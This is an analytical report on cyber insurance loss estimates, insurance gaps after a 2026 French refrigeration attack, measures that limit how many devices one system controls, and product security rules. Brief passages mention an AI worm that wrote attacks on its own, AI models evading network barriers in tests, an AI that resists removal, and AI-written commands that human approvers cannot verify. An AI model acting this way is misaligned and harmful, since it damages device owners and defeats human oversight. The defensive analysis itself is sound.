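Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. For 2026, every syndicate must report its estimated losses from the events listed in Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*. These include cyber risks, terrorism, earthquakes, floods and windstorms. Earlier editions of the full specification have included an attack on the power grid, a failure of cloud services and a ransomware outbreak.

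Lloyd's uses these estimates to limit how much risk a syndicate may take. Under its guidelines for syndicates with their own models, the estimated loss from one scenario must not exceed 80% of the syndicate's capital and expected profit combined, or 30% after payments from its reinsurers. A syndicate with £100 million in capital and £10 million in expected profit could risk up to £88 million before reinsurance and £33 million after it. If its estimate is too low, the syndicate may sell more cyber insurance than it can safely support.

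*Business Blackout*, which Lloyd's published with the University of Cambridge in 2015, is one of the few insurance studies about one intruder controlling many machines. In its scenario, malware hides in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States, then makes 50 generators overload and burn out, causing a blackout that affects 93 million people. The estimated cost to the US economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay roughly $21 billion to $71 billion, less than a tenth of the total in either case.

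A better-known figure comes from a 2023 scenario, also produced with Cambridge, of simultaneous attacks on several financial organisations. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* reports potential losses of $3.5 trillion in economic output over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. This average is less than 1% of what the world produces in five years.

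The $3.5 trillion is more than 100 times Georgiou's figure, mainly because it includes losses to everyone, insured or not. Lloyd's says that such scenarios are meant to encourage creative thinking and do not replace the compulsory scenarios or provide inputs for them. The scenario also concerns payments between banks, so it is poor evidence about what hijacked machines could do.

### Estimates compared with actual events

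The CrowdStrike failure was the largest recent test of insurers' estimates of the cost of a shared fault. Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The insured share was low partly because large companies bear the first part of a loss themselves, and many policies pay for lost business only after several hours of interruption.

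| Event | Type of loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Long outage at a cloud provider, 2019 model | Insured, United States | $14.3 billion |
| Large-scale data loss, 2019 model | Insured, United States | More than $22 billion |
| Most severe malware scenario, 2024 model | Insured, worldwide | More than $26 billion |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Insured, worldwide | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
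| AWS outage, October 2025 | Insured | $38 million to $581 million |
| French refrigeration attack, October 2026 | Total, insured or not | Tens of millions of euros |

The two figures from 2019 come from a study by CyberCube and the broker Guy Carpenter, which Claims Journal reported in *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019). The figure for the AWS outage is also CyberCube's.

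The actual events cost much less than the modelled ones, but they were also milder, so the difference does not show that the models overestimate losses. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes and nobody was trying to do damage, while the 2024 scenarios involve a destructive attack. The AWS outage lasted about 15 hours, which many companies could wait out.

These estimates don't provide an independent check either. Modelling firms produced them within days or weeks, before insurers had settled most claims, so they partly reflect the same assumptions that need testing. The width of the ranges is more informative. CyberCube knew which company had failed, when and for how long, yet its highest figure for the AWS outage was 15 times its lowest. An estimate for an attack that has never happened should be at least that uncertain.

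### Who pays for the spoiled food?

French supermarkets may have to bear most of the loss themselves. Insurers told Reuters that cyber insurance may pay for an investigation or public relations advice but typically excludes physical losses (*French supermarkets' cyber insurance unlikely to cover food losses, insurers say*, The Straits Times). Intermarché said its insurance did not cover this type of incident.

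Property insurance often has the opposite gap. Warring, Kraatz-Dunkel and colleagues explain in *The Cost of Losing Your Cool* (2026) that many property policies now exclude damage from cyberattacks, though some make an exception for fire. Covering spoiled stock often requires an addition to the policy or separate equipment breakdown insurance, which may also exclude cyberattacks. A shop with both cyber and property insurance could therefore receive nothing for its spoiled food.

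Shops in Estonia and Germany may also find that their insurance does not cover losses from a cyberattack. An Estonian insurance specialist quoted in ERR News' *Insurance won't cover cyberattack damage to stores, experts warn* advised shops to set money aside for such an attack. In Germany, according to Noerr's *Cyberattack Causing Property Damage* (2026), property insurance usually pays for a fire whatever caused it, but cover for spoiled food is doubtful. Some policies cover malicious damage only if it is direct, and a lawyer might argue that the intruder damaged the food indirectly, by damaging the cooling system. Broader policies may exclude stock lost when a refrigeration system malfunctions.

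How much insurers will pay in France is still unclear. The Insurer, a trade publication, could not tell from the affected retailers' public filings whether any of them had cover for stock spoiled by a cyberattack. The 15 or more fires may produce the largest claims.

Some insurers had already recognised that their models missed attacks on companies with an unusual technology in common. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a 2026 paper by the insurer AXIS, Gallagher, Moody's and Munich Re, says that catastrophe models concentrate on widespread malware and cloud outages, and leave out many events that cause very large losses at a few companies. Its example is the 2024 theft of data from customers of Snowflake, a data storage company, who had configured their accounts similarly.

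The freezer attacks fit part of this description. The victims shared a product that few people outside the industry had heard of, and the attacks later spread to other countries, which matches the paper's description of what follows an early success. But an average loss of about €50,000 per shop is not severe by the standards of commercial insurance. Such an attack would affect an insurer that specialises in food shops much more than one with customers in every industry.

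The paper also explains that adding these events is difficult because products, industries and countries can combine in a vast number of ways, and an insurer may refuse to believe in a combination that has never caused a loss.

### Losses that the figures leave out

Most losses from cyberattacks are uninsured. Pain cites guesses of $1 trillion to $8 trillion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, while insurers collected $12 billion to $14 billion in cyber premiums in 2022. The guesses are too rough to give an exact share, but premiums were less than 2% of even the lowest guess. Total insured losses are also limited, because each policy states the most the insurer will pay.

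War exclusions can lower the figures further. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blame on Russia, damaged its computers in 2017. Several insurers refused to pay because they regarded the attack as an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers later settled. Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's has required new and renewed cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

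France blames Iran for the October attacks, which could complicate any insurance claims for them. A court might find that the loss of refrigeration at 7% of a country's supermarkets did not impair the state seriously enough for the exclusion to apply. A successful attack on the power grid would be more likely to trigger it, so the exclusion may remove the worst events from insurers' estimates.

Insurers have reason to set such limits, since one blackout could bring claims from nearly all their customers in a region. Georgiou notes that cyber policies are also likely to exclude a cloud outage caused by a widespread power failure. Estimated cyber losses could therefore be low even for a very damaging attack on the grid.

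The estimates also largely leave out deaths and injuries. The standard German cyber terms cover only financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage. If an intruder altered infusion pumps, other insurance might compensate the patients, but the cyber estimate could include little more than the hospital's lost income. Georgiou's model covers only companies, so its total also leaves out household losses such as a hijacked camera or a ruined home freezer.

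### What insurers stand to gain

Insurers and their suppliers benefit from concern about large attacks. After the French attack, a Beazley manager said prices for European retailers could rise, and the broker Aon recommended special cover for perishable goods, a type of cover it arranges. Pain wrote his report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. He suggests that governments might pay for the most extreme losses, which would let insurers sell more cyber policies with less risk to themselves.

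They also have a reason to appear reassuring. Investors are more likely to back cyber insurance if the worst case looks survivable, and the Steering Group says it wants to attract capital and help the market grow. Moody's, which launched the group, sells risk models.

The figures still have some value despite these interests. An insurer has to pay insured losses even if it underestimated them, so it has a strong reason to estimate them accurately. It has much less reason to estimate damage that its policies exclude.

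### How insurers treat AI

In the 2025 survey, specialists regarded large language models as relevant to current attacks, but did not expect artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities, to become a potential risk for more than five years. The Steering Group's 2026 paper does not list AI as a separate cause of joint losses. It describes how a successful attack makes further attacks likely, because attackers repeat methods that have worked.

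AI could speed up that process. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues tested, for example, wrote attacks for different machines without human help. An analyst could include this in an existing model by assuming that attackers reach more customers or strike more often, but insurers have no claims data from which to estimate either increase. These adjustments also would not represent an AI that resists removal, because the models generally assume that companies can restore their systems within days or weeks.

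## Which measures limit how many devices one system can control?

Owners and makers can limit how many devices one system reaches, which commands the devices accept, and how much harm those commands do. The most dependable measures are those that nobody can switch off over a network, such as a safety switch wired into a heater. Most others rely on a password, a server or a person, and may fail for many devices at once. Laws are getting stricter, but mainly for new products. None of the main European, British or American product rules in force in December 2026 would have required anyone to repair or replace the unsupported refrigeration controllers in France.

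### Keeping devices off the open internet

The simplest way to limit how many devices one system can reach is to stop devices from accepting connections from the open internet. Technicians can instead connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that admits only approved users, or through a gateway on a private mobile network. Amir Preminger of Claroty told Infosecurity Magazine that updates alone do not make an exposed controller safe. He advised owners to use such links, list their equipment and know who can access each device.

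After the October attacks, CERT-FR gave owners similar advice, summarized in menow.fr's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés*. The first step was to remove a controller's public connection, whether or not an intruder had reached the controller. A factory reset can erase an intruder's changes, but restoring the same connection afterward lets the intruder back in.

A VPN does not keep out someone who has stolen an account, and a contractor's account may give access to the networks of several chains. It also does not affect connections that a device opens itself, so a controller that nobody can contact from outside may still accept commands from its maker's server. Private networks can have too few internal access restrictions, as the one in Poland did.

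Segmentation limits how far an intruder can go after getting in. Suppose a chain has 400 shops with 170 controllers each. On one undivided network, an intruder who breaks into a single shop might reach all 68,000 controllers. If firewalls let each controller communicate only with its own shop's supervisor, the intruder can reach only that shop's 170. But head office will probably want a program that can manage every shop, and whoever controls that program can reach all 68,000. In the Booz Allen tests, AI models got past some barriers by using connections that the equipment already trusted.

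A chain of shops that needs only temperature readings can use a data diode, which has a light source at the shop's end and a light sensor at the other. Readings can leave the shop, but the hardware cannot carry a command back. This protects the devices from remote control, but technicians have to visit the shop to adjust or update anything.

### Separate passwords and permission checks

If every device has its own password or key, a thief who obtains one can operate only one device. This works only if the passwords are random. Jacobs describes two flaws in Copeland's controllers: anyone could calculate the daily password from the date, and an outsider could work out an administrator password from information that was known or easy to obtain. Passwords like these give little protection, even if they differ between devices. Random passwords have to be stored somewhere, though, and anyone who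 obtains a contractor's list of 68,000 passwords could operate all the devices on it.

Makers' servers also need the permission check that DJI's lacked. That check does not stop an employee whose account is allowed to operate every device, but a maker can reduce this danger with a quota. If a support engineer may send commands to 50 devices a day and needs a colleague's approval for more, a thief with the engineer's password can disturb at most 50 households a day instead of millions.

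The server enforces the quota, so an intruder who controls the server can remove it. For stronger protection, the customer's phone can sign each command with a key that the server never holds, so that the server can pass commands on but cannot create them. This is less convenient, because a customer who loses the phone needs another way to prove ownership, and the maker can no longer adjust the device automatically.

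### Firmware checks and limits on settings

An intruder could also have installed malicious firmware on Copeland's controllers, according to a researcher quoted by Jacobs. A device can prevent this by checking the maker's digital signature before it runs any firmware. It should also block downgrades, since an intruder could otherwise install a genuine older version with a known flaw. Signature checks would probably have made little difference in France, because the intruders seem to have used the controllers' ordinary commands.

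Limits on settings would have been more useful there. A frozen-food cabinet does not need to accept a set point of 150 °C or an all-night defrost. An installer could cap the set point at −15 °C and allow one 45-minute defrost in any six hours. Unlike the limits in the Danfoss freezer manual, these must be set where a remote user cannot change them, such as on a switch inside the controller.

A controller can also limit how fast a setting changes. If a freezer's set point could rise by only 2 °C an hour, raising it from −22 °C to 0 °C would take 11 hours, and staff might notice in the morning before the food thawed. But makers sell the same controller for many uses, so they tend to set wide limits, and technicians may remove narrow ones that interfere with their work.

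Limits on individual devices do not prevent harm from many devices acting together. For example, 1.5 million heaters switching on at once could use up Europe's 3,000 MW power reserve. If each heater waits a random time of up to ten minutes before switching on, demand rises by about 5 MW a second, and power stations have time to respond. Since 2022, Great Britain has required new home and workplace car chargers to include a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes. The charger's firmware applies the delay, so an intruder who replaced the firmware could remove the delay.

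### Human approval

A management program can hold a command until a person approves it. The rule can depend on the number of devices. For example, a technician could shut down one cabinet without approval but would need a colleague's agreement to shut down 400 shops. This would catch many honest mistakes if the colleague can see how many devices the command would affect.

But someone who approves fifty routine requests a day may stop reading them. If an AI writes both the command and the explanation, the person may have no independent way to check what the command will do. Fu and colleagues noted that human error causes many failures in data centres, and wanted better tools to show operators the likely effect of their actions. Approval also protects only the devices that accept commands solely through that program.

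### Cut-outs that need no computer

A thermal cut-out is a switch that opens a heater's circuit when it gets too hot. It contains no program, so an intruder can't change it remotely. If defrost heaters caused the fires and the 50 °C cold rooms in France, cut-outs set to open at 15 °C might have prevented both. They would not have saved the frozen food, which thaws well below that temperature. Cut-outs can also fail with age, and technicians sometimes bypass one that trips too often.

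Large plants often use programmable safety controllers for this job, but these can be attacked too. In 2017, intruders put malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch to block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. By luck, the tampering made some of the controllers shut the plant down safely, and the owner investigated.

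### Manual operation

A local override lets staff make a machine ignore the network. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid is some evidence that manual operation works. Intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored everyone's power within about six hours. The intruders had also damaged the remote-control equipment, so staff kept operating some breakers by hand for months.

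Companies whose staff know the equipment can manage an attack on thirty substations. An attack on 700 shops requires many more technicians, and the response to an attack on a million homes would depend on the owners. People also have to notice the problem. Intruders in France disabled alarms at some shops, but they could not have silenced a separate thermometer with its own battery and siren. Someone would still have to be close enough to hear the siren at night.

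### Updating a few devices first

Suppose a maker wants to update the firmware on ten million devices. It can send the update to 1% of them, or 100,000, and then wait. If many of those devices stop reporting to the server, the maker cancels the release and the other 9.9 million keep the old version. If nothing goes wrong, the maker updates another 10% and then the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of customers first, the file might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

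If an update goes first to 100,000 of ten million devices, that stage will miss some faults. A fault that affects one device in 100,000 may go unnoticed, but it would disable only about 100 devices in total. A fault that appears only on 29 February is far more serious, because the update could pass every stage and then stop all ten million devices on the same day. The first 100,000 devices also need to include every hardware version in use.

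Releasing updates in stages offers less protection against an intruder who controls the update server, because the intruder can skip the stages or write an update that behaves normally until every device has it.

Some devices keep the old firmware in a second part of their memory and return to it if the new version fails to start. This can save a technician's visit, but it doesn't help if the new version starts properly and then does the wrong thing. The cheapest chips may not have enough memory for two versions.

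### Fast updates or slow ones?

While the maker waits, 9.9 million devices still have any flaw the update fixes. Publishing the update can make an attack more likely, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that one update in 1,000 disables every device that installs it, and that the first stage always reveals the fault. Sending each update to everyone at once then disables an average of 10,000 devices per update, while sending it to 1% first disables 100. But if *q* is the chance that a worm disables all the waiting devices before they get the update, the wait adds an average loss of *q* × 9.9 million. The two methods do equally badly when

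100 + 9,900,000 × *q* = 10,000

which gives *q* = 0.001. Under these assumptions, the maker should wait if an attack during the delay is less likely than a disastrous fault in the update. That favours slow release for new features, and release within hours for a flaw that criminals are already using.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will push makers towards fast updates by requiring them, where applicable, to install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out or postpones them. It also requires them to separate security updates from new features where they can, and these smaller updates should be less likely to go wrong. Automatic updates protect the many owners who would never install one themselves, but they also give more power to whoever controls the update server and signing key, because a malicious update no longer needs the owner's consent.

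Makers can limit how many devices one stolen key can reach by using a different key to sign updates for each model. If a maker has ten million devices divided equally among ten models, one stolen key would reach one million devices instead of all ten million. A maker can also require two employees to sign each update, so that one dishonest person cannot release it alone. Both measures help only if a thief cannot steal all the keys from the same place.

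A US rule shows how restricting suppliers can conflict with repairing their products. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes electronic equipment for sale, barred new models of foreign-made home routers. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers To Covered List* explains that the rules generally prohibit changes to older models too. Without an exception, makers could not have repaired flaws in routers that people already owned. The FCC waived this prohibition for updates the same day, initially until 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer Routers to Banned Equipment List* (2026).

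Unsupported devices, which Fu and colleagues call "zombie devices", usually get no updates. Makers sometimes make exceptions, as Copeland did when it issued a fix for its E2 controller after support had ended. But IT Pro reports that Danfoss's recent fixes appear not to have covered its older models. If no fix is available, an owner can only disconnect the device, put a secure gateway in front of it or replace it.

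### Buying from several makers

Using devices of several makes can prevent a total loss, but it creates more work. If each make has two serious flaws a year, a company that uses four makes has eight flaws to repair instead of two, and an intruder has more chances to break into some of its devices. A small company with one technician may well be safer with a single make that it keeps up to date. A power company has more staff and much more to lose from a total failure, so using several makes is probably worth the extra work.

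European-made solar inverters cost 20% to 40% more than Chinese ones, which adds about 2% to the cost of a whole solar system, according to industry data cited by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney in *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*. An analyst quoted in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) puts the inverter price difference at 10% to 20%. The extra cost is modest on either estimate, but some European makers have fewer local technicians in central and eastern Europe.

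Changing from Chinese to European makers removes the danger that the Chinese government could force a maker to act, but it does not by itself add variety. A European maker's server can also have flaws, and researchers have found some in the German maker SMA's products. A more direct remedy would be to limit how much power any one server can switch. Europe has more than 200,000 MW of Chinese-made inverters, so keeping each server below Europe's 3,000 MW reserve would require at least 67 servers under separate control.

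### Security rules for makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are using. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives a break-in at a maker's update service as an example of a severe incident.

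The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. New products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, come with secure settings, and protect commands against unauthorized changes. Makers must also list the main software components in each product, which should make it easier to trace a shared library like Treck's. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

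Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that the Act can also cover the cloud server behind a product, such as one that lets customers operate a household device remotely. A missing permission check like DJI's would therefore probably break the rules. Makers must handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Cars and medical devices are exempt. The Act does not limit how many devices one server may control.

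Britain's product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, apply only to consumer devices, so they do not cover a refrigeration controller sold only to businesses. Makers may not give all their consumer devices the same factory password. This addresses the weakness that the Mirai botnet used. Makers must also publish a contact for people who find flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, but the rules set no minimum period.

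### Restrictions on foreign suppliers

A US Commerce Department rule in effect since 17 March 2025 bans Chinese and Russian software for automated driving and external communication in connected cars from model year 2027. It also bans Chinese and Russian hardware for external communication from model year 2030. The aim is to stop a foreign government from using a supplier to reach American cars. The rule does not address ordinary flaws in an approved maker's website, such as those researchers found at Kia and Subaru.

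The FCC's router rule of 23 March 2026 applies to new models made in any foreign country, including those made by American companies. In July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made inverters that connect to the grid and can communicate remotely, along with some mobile robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that sellers may still import and sell models the FCC had already authorized. Where a router is made is also only a rough guide to its security, since one made in the United States can have the same flawed software library as one made elsewhere.

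In April 2026 the European Commission told the bodies that distribute EU money to exclude projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers. ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026) lists the countries concerned as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Among projects connected to the EU grid, only those that funders had notified by 1 May and submitted for a decision before 1 November 2026 could still use these inverters, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Off-grid projects outside the EU have until 15 April 2027, and the Commission can make exceptions, for example for long delays.

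Abnett and colleagues calculate that the restriction could affect more than a fifth of new solar capacity. Jan Krčmář of the Czech Solar Association told them he expected installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next one to three years. His association, which includes Huawei as a member, opposes the measure. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expects a fall of only 3% in EU solar and storage installations between 2027 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). Countries that rely heavily on EU money could see a much larger fall than the EU as a whole.

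Lithuania has banned remote Chinese access to the management systems of solar, wind and storage facilities. This limits who can send commands. Owners can keep their inverters, but they have to get updates another way.

### Equipment already installed

| Rule | Start | Effect on equipment already in use |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must report attacks on older products too |
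| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | None, unless someone substantially modifies the product |
| British product security rules | 29 April 2024 | None for products sold earlier |
| US connected vehicle rule | Model year 2027 for software, 2030 for hardware | None for cars from earlier model years |
| US router rule | 23 March 2026 | Owners may keep their routers, and makers may update them under a waiver |
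| US inverter rule | 28 July 2026 | Owners may keep their inverters |
| EU inverter funding rule | April 2026, with a cut-off on 1 November | None for existing plants |

Only the EU reporting duty would have applied to the old refrigeration controllers in France, and it took effect a month before the attack. It covers products sold before December 2027, including unsupported ones. If the intruders used a flaw in a Danfoss controller, Danfoss had to report it once it knew. But reporting a flaw does not repair it, and the duty applies only after someone has used the flaw.

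News reports disagree about whether the restriction applies to inverters already in use. Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026) says that existing solar plants must gradually switch to inverters from safer manufacturers. Abnett and colleagues report that the restriction covers only new and unfinished projects. Their account fits better with a rule about funding, which is how Világgazdaság also describes the restriction.

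A proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, a separate law, could go further by allowing authorities to recall or phase out equipment already in use if they judge the supplier to be high-risk, according to PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers*. Negotiations had not finished by mid-November 2026, according to pv magazine Deutschland's *ESMC-Dashboard* (2026). The revision would still not cover old equipment from a trusted supplier, such as a Danish refrigeration controller.

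Rules for owners can cover equipment already in use. Gândul notes that Romanian law makes whoever owns or manages a system responsible for its security. A shop can disconnect an old controller from the internet in an afternoon, while a rule that covers only new products may take decades to apply to every machine in use.
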